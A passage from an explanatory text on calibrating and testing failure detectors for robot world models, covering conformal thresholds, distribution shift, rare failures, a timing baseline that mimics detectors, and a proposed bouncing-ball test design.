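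### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain, or not act on the prediction. For a robot, this usually means stopping, which is safe if its hand is empty but perhaps not if it is halfway through pouring boiling water.

Asking a person works for slow tasks, such as deciding whether a stack of plates will hold, but not when a robot has to catch a ball that lands in half a second. Frequent false alarms also take up people's time and may lead them to ignore the detector.

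Another view helps if the missing information is visible from somewhere else. For example, a second camera might show that a cup is resting on a hidden ledge. More pictures of the superball wouldn't reveal its restitution, but a small test drop would. Each added view is also another chance for a false alarm, as with Chang and colleagues' cameras, so the developer needs to adjust the threshold to the number of views.

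The robot can also choose another plan. It might use a conventional solver to recalculate the motion, or penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar states. Often the best alternative is a plan that works whichever prediction is right, such as waiting for the ball to stop bouncing so that the height of the bounce doesn't matter.

### Matching the alarm to the decision

The 6.5-diameter error in case A is harmless for the robot that waits, but it makes the plan fail for one that tries to catch the ball on its first bounce. An alarm should therefore depend on whether an error could change the choice of action, and how much worse the result would be if it did.

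*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* puts this idea into practice. In its experiments, a world model generates a video for each possible action, and a planner favours the action with the best predicted result. The paper measures the quality of each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. Its detector, called a certificate, compares the planner's choice with each alternative action b:

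certificate = predicted value of the choice − predicted value of b − ε × D

Here ε is the model's estimated error, and D measures how differently the training data covers the planner's choice and b. The planner's choice is trustworthy if the certificate is above −τ for every alternative b with enough training data, where τ is the largest acceptable regret.

Suppose τ is 0.10 and ε × D is 0.20. If the planner's choice has a predicted value of 0.80 and the only alternative has 0.50, the certificate is 0.10 and the choice passes. If the alternative has 0.78 instead, the certificate is −0.18 and the choice fails. The model's estimated error is the same in both decisions, but it is large enough for the alternative to be better by more than τ only in the second.

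On a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The researchers then selected the 22% of decisions whose generated frames most closely matched real ones. These decisions were worse than the ones left out, with an average regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26.

The certificate also helps to choose a response. When about 5% of the training clips showed actions other than the usual one, averaging 16 generated videos per action, rather than using one, reduced regret from 0.17 to 0.12. When only 0.5% did, averaging left regret above 0.68, because repeated samples contained the same systematic error. Collecting 300 new clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

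The certificate requires the training data, which outsiders often can't obtain, and a way to score each predicted outcome. It also estimates the model's error from held-out clips like those in training. If the held-out clips contain only ordinary balls, the estimate won't reflect the superball's bounce, and the certificate can pass a plan to catch the ball at 2.5 diameters.

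## Setting thresholds and testing a detector

Developers usually set a detector's threshold from held-out cases, and the threshold is reliable only if new scenes resemble them.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold using only predictions that turned out to be right:

1. Collect n correct predictions on scenes that neither the model nor the detector trained on.
2. Compute the signal for each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
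3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm on a new prediction if its score is above the threshold.

With 99 scores and a target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new prediction is also right and comes from the same kind of scene, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100 when added to the 99 held-out scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 91st or higher, which has a probability of 10 in 100. This reasoning works for any signal and needs no examples of failure.

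The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 scores the developer might have collected. If a set happens to contain unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low. For a single set of 99, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 5% and 16%.

Adding 1 to n matters most in small sets. With 10 scores and a target of 5%, k is 11. There is no 11th score, so no threshold from this set can meet the target. A developer who used the highest score would get a false-alarm rate of up to 1 in 11, or 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits this correction, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

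A robot's run or a long video produces many scores, and a single high score triggers an alarm. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of scores, as it does when a judge asks several questions about one video. A developer can avoid this by calibrating on the highest score in each run, or by using a threshold that varies over time but is high enough that most successful runs never cross it.

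Liu and colleagues compared thresholds set separately for each moment with thresholds set for the whole run. For the part of their detector that scores the current camera image, the whole-run version raised balanced accuracy from 62% to 74% on one robot control model. But the average first alarm on a failed run came 45% of the way through instead of 15%, counting missed failures as alarms at the end. They also point out that if two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, accepting an alarm from either guarantees only a combined rate of at most 20%.

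### When new scenes differ from the held-out ones

The bound assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Drawing all the cases at random from the same collection of scenes satisfies this assumption, but an out-of-distribution scene generally violates it. Agia and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* both state their bounds for successful runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate a robot can all break the assumption.

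In case B, the ordinary ball in strange light had a Mahalanobis distance of 4, above the threshold of 3. Suppose that threshold came from 99 correct predictions in ordinary light, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. If a robot then moves to a room where the light is always strange in this way, every correct prediction there may cause a false alarm.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound limits only false alarms. A detector that scored predictions at random would satisfy it, flagging about 10% of both correct and wrong predictions. Calibration also doesn't help with the superball in case A, because its distance before the bounce is 0.

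Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how well thresholds set on familiar scenes work in new ones. They set each threshold on 50 successful simulated runs and then moved the objects to new positions. On one set of tasks, action entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 but a balanced accuracy of only 63%. That AUROC implies some threshold would have reached at least 71%, so the choice of threshold explains much of the low accuracy.

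The paper's own signal measures how much the robot model's planned actions vary under small random changes to the model's weights. It did much better on the same tasks, with an AUROC of 0.96 and a balanced accuracy of 90%. On another set of tasks, its AUROC was only 0.64, too low for any threshold to make it a good detector.

New tasks can cause similar problems. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated detectors on successful runs and tested them on both familiar and new tasks. In one experiment, the balanced accuracy of Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones, while that of their own detector, which learned from labelled successes and failures, fell only from 85% to 83%. In a different benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance did better on new tasks than on familiar ones. Balanced accuracy combines misses with false alarms,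 so we can't tell from these figures how far the false-alarm rate moved from its target. Hristov and colleagues' sphere experiment did measure false alarms, and a prediction-error threshold set on a few versions of the scene flagged 69% of lawful clips in the others.

### When failures are rare

When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1% of predictions are failures, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 predictions, it catches 90 of the 100 failures but also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct predictions. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

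The table shows how this share depends on the false-alarm rate. It fixes the number of caught failures at 90, which is optimistic because a detector with a stricter threshold normally catches fewer.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 90% |

Lower target rates also require more data. Scores from n correct predictions can support a target no lower than 1/(n + 1), so a developer needs at least 99 correct predictions for a target of 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%.

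Whether a detector is worth having depends on the cost of its mistakes as well as their number. If p is the share of predictions that fail and d is the share of failures caught, acting on the alarms pays off as long as the false-alarm rate is below

p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm)

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.9, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.9% if catching a failure prevents as much harm as a false alarm causes. If a broken glass is ten times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the limit rises to 9%, and the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate is worthwhile even though 85% of its alarms are false.

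Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derived a limit of this kind for simulated robots that stop and start again after an alarm. Stopping a doomed run saves the time it would have wasted, while stopping a good run means a reset and another attempt. Even with an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately, stopping early saved time overall only if the false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. With one real detector, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, the robot spent more time per completed task than if it had never stopped early. These limits are strict partly because every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time. A higher false-alarm rate could be acceptable for a robot that can break things.

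The researchers also tested what else a robot could do after an alarm by restoring saved moments from each run and trying again from there. In one setting with 66 failed runs, they found only 14 with a moment from which carrying on had a good chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised this to 34. In the other 32 runs, an alarm could do little except trigger a restart.

### A clock that looks like a failure detector

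Robot tests often stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing robot continue until time runs out. Failed runs in these tests are therefore longer, which gives a detector more chances to raise an alarm. In *EgoOddball*, Li and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the detector's signal with a clock. The clock's score is the number of steps since the run began, and it uses no camera or other sensor data. They calibrated it on successful runs in the same way as the real detectors.

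When a real robot pushed a chair, for instance, the calibrated clock raised its alarm at step 24. Successful runs ended between steps 12 and 24, and failed ones between steps 40 and 84. The clock flagged all ten failures and two of the ten successes, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. GPT-4o, the best detector tested on the same runs, reached 95%, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

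The researchers also reran FIPER, which combines how unfamiliar the camera images are and how widely the planned actions spread, on its five original tasks. The fourth column of the table gives the highest balanced accuracy that any clock could reach. The fifth gives FIPER's balanced accuracy on only the runs still going after a quarter of the maximum time.

| Task | FIPER | Clock | Limit for any clock | FIPER after a quarter of the time |
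|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66.1% | 72.6% | 75.9% | 54.7% |
| Stacking | 73.2% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 60.1% |
| PushT | 71.2% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 53.3% |
| Pretzel | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 66.9% |
| PushChair | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | too few runs |

On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, every failed run lasted the full 38 steps. The clock and FIPER both caught nearly all the failures, but the clock passed 94% of the successful runs and FIPER only 44%. On Stacking, the clock never raised an alarm because its threshold, set from the lengths of successful calibration runs, was too high.

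Anyone can calculate the limit for a clock from the lengths of the runs, without running a detector. A clock that raises its alarm after step τ catches every failed run longer than τ and passes every successful run that has ended by then. If F_S(τ) and F_F(τ) are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step τ, its balanced accuracy is

½ [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

The limit is the highest value of this expression for any τ. On PushT, about 99% of the successful runs but none of the failed ones have ended by a certain step, so the limit is 99.5%. The researchers calculated this limit for 25 published sets of robot runs, and it was at least 76% in 21 of them. In most of the others, successful runs, like failed ones, tended to last until time ran out.

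A controlled experiment confirmed the cause by changing only when runs ended. In 816 new simulated runs with one robot control model, the clock's balanced accuracy was 50.0% when every run lasted a fixed time and 96.5% when runs stopped at success.

Comparing runs at a fixed time removes the clock's advantage. The test includes only the runs still going at that time and checks whether the detector has already raised an alarm. A clock gives the same answer for all of them, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. FIPER did better than chance on Sorting and Stacking, but not on PushT at any of the times tested.

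Time-weighted accuracy also offers some protection. It gives full credit for passing a successful run, but the credit for catching a failure shrinks as the alarm gets later. For example, an alarm three-quarters of the way through the maximum time earns a quarter of the credit. Clocks raise their alarms late, and the calibrated clock never significantly beat FIPER on this measure. On PushT, it scored 52.5% against FIPER's 55.4%. But a clock set to the best possible step would have reached 57.0% on PushT and would also have beaten FIPER on Stacking.

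These results do not prove that FIPER is just tracking elapsed time. On PushT, it raised an alarm before the calibrated clock would have in about 79% of the failures it caught. Elapsed time is also useful information, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably in trouble. The problem is crediting a detector's camera input for performance that a clock could match.

In a further test with 1,248 runs of equal length, the researchers measured whether adding camera images improved a detector that already used the task, the time, and the robot's state and actions. The images raised AUROC by only 0.0035, well below the 0.02 threshold they had set in advance for a useful gain. The test covered only two tasks and one way of using the images.

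Choosing a detector's settings on the test runs can also inflate its score, and FIPER's original procedure chose them this way. When the researchers chose the settings on half of the test runs and scored the detector on the other half, its time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and by 15 on Pretzel.

A physical prediction usually covers a clip of fixed length, which avoids the problem. But if each clip ends when the ball comes to rest, bouncier balls will have longer clips. A detector that scores each clip by its highest error at any point will then tend to give those clips higher scores, even if it has learned nothing about bouncing.

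### Calibrating with altered scenes

If new scenes will differ from the old ones, a developer can add altered scenes to the held-out set. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested this with SAFE, an existing detector that uses a small network to predict failure from a robot model's internal states. They ran the robot again with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions, and used these runs to train SAFE, calibrate it, or both. The test runs contained larger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

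The table shows F1 scores for two control models on a real robot arm. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that correspond to real failures. "10% target" means the intended false-alarm rate was 10%, and "average" is the average score over a range of targets.

| Detector | π0, 10% target | π0, average | π0-FAST, 10% target | π0-FAST, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 73% | 73% | 77% | 77% |
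| SAFE | 17% | 41% | 63% | 75% |
| Altered scenes in calibration only | 18% | 45% | 62% | 75% |
| Altered scenes in training only | 45% | 58% | 77% | 81% |
| Altered scenes in both | 30% | 54% | 69% | 81% |

Adding altered scenes only to the calibration data made almost no difference at the 10% target. Adding them to the training data helped much more, probably because it improved the signal, whereas calibration only moves the threshold. For π0, an F1 of 17% means SAFE caught only about one failure in ten, unless most of its alarms were false.

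For π0, raising an alarm on every run gave a higher F1 than any version of the detector, at any target. This doesn't make the detector useless, because about 58% of the π0 runs failed, which gives constant alarms a high F1. Judges that flagged nearly every video-game clip also got a high F1 this way.

In simulation, the researchers also varied lighting, table surface and sentence structure, but the combined set of alterations generally did worse than extra objects and simple rewordings alone. They acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal bound on false alarms when scenes change in arbitrary ways. F1 does not measure how close the false-alarm rate came to 10% in the changed scenes. The real-robot thresholds were based on at most 31 successful runs.

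Even if new scenes come from the same mixture as the calibration set, the bound applies only to the mixture as a whole. Suppose half the held-out scenes have ordinary light and half have strange light. A threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 10% could have a rate of 2% in ordinary light and 18% in strange light, and a robot that works only in strange light would have the higher rate. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of light solves this if the robot can tell which kind it is in and the developer has enough correct predictions for each.

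A higher threshold also causes more misses. Raising the Mahalanobis threshold from 3 to 4.5 would stop the detector from flagging the strangely lit ball, but it would also make the detector miss a recorded rebound 2 diameters above average, because both have a distance of 4.

### A test for physical predictions

A test of a detector for physical predictions should show whether it responds to the model's errors or only to unfamiliar scenes. The two bouncing balls suggest one way to do this:

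1. **Define failure in advance.** Choose a quantity and a tolerance, such as rebound height to within one diameter. Label each prediction by the model's own error, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend for classifiers.
2. **Make matched scenes.** Simulate each drop four times, combining an ordinary ball or a superball with ordinary or strange light. Keep the camera, drop height and clip length the same.
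3. **Fix the threshold.** Choose the detector's settings on separate scenes, calibrate it on at least 99 correct predictions, and leave it unchanged during the test.
4. **Include trivial baselines.** Calibrate the average brightness and the length of each clip as if they were signals, and include a detector that always raises an alarm.
5. **Report each combination separately.** Give the number of failures caught, the number of false alarms and how early the alarms came.

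The invented results below come from a detector that responds only to appearance. It flags 10% of predictions in ordinary light and 90% in strange light, whether they are right or wrong.

| Light | Ball | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 1 of 10 | 19 of 190 |
| strange | ordinary | 18 of 20 | 162 of 180 |
| ordinary | superball | 20 of 200 | no correct predictions |
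| strange | superball | 180 of 200 | no correct predictions |

The detector's balanced accuracy is 51% over all four combinations of ball and lighting. It would have been 88% if the developer had tested only ordinary balls in ordinary light and superballs in strange light. A detector that used only average brightness would probably do just as well, which is why the baselines matter.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same risk with real images. They scored 20 recorded runs of the chair-pushing robot by how far the camera images from the opening steps were from those of successful runs. These scores predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. They then edited the images but left the outcomes unchanged. Darkening the images reduced the AUROC to 0.77, blurring them to 0.47 and covering a quarter of the picture to 0.33, even though all three edits raised the distance scores.

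For a superball that looks ordinary, the test also needs a version that gives the detector a way to recognise it, such as a stated coefficient of restitution or footage of an earlier bounce. Otherwise even an ideal detector would miss the ball, and the test could not separate good detectors from bad ones. The developer can then repeat the procedure with changes in gravity, friction or weight, and with real footage.

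Each combination needs enough cases for its own estimate. With 2 false alarms in 20 correct predictions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%, but with 20 in 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%.
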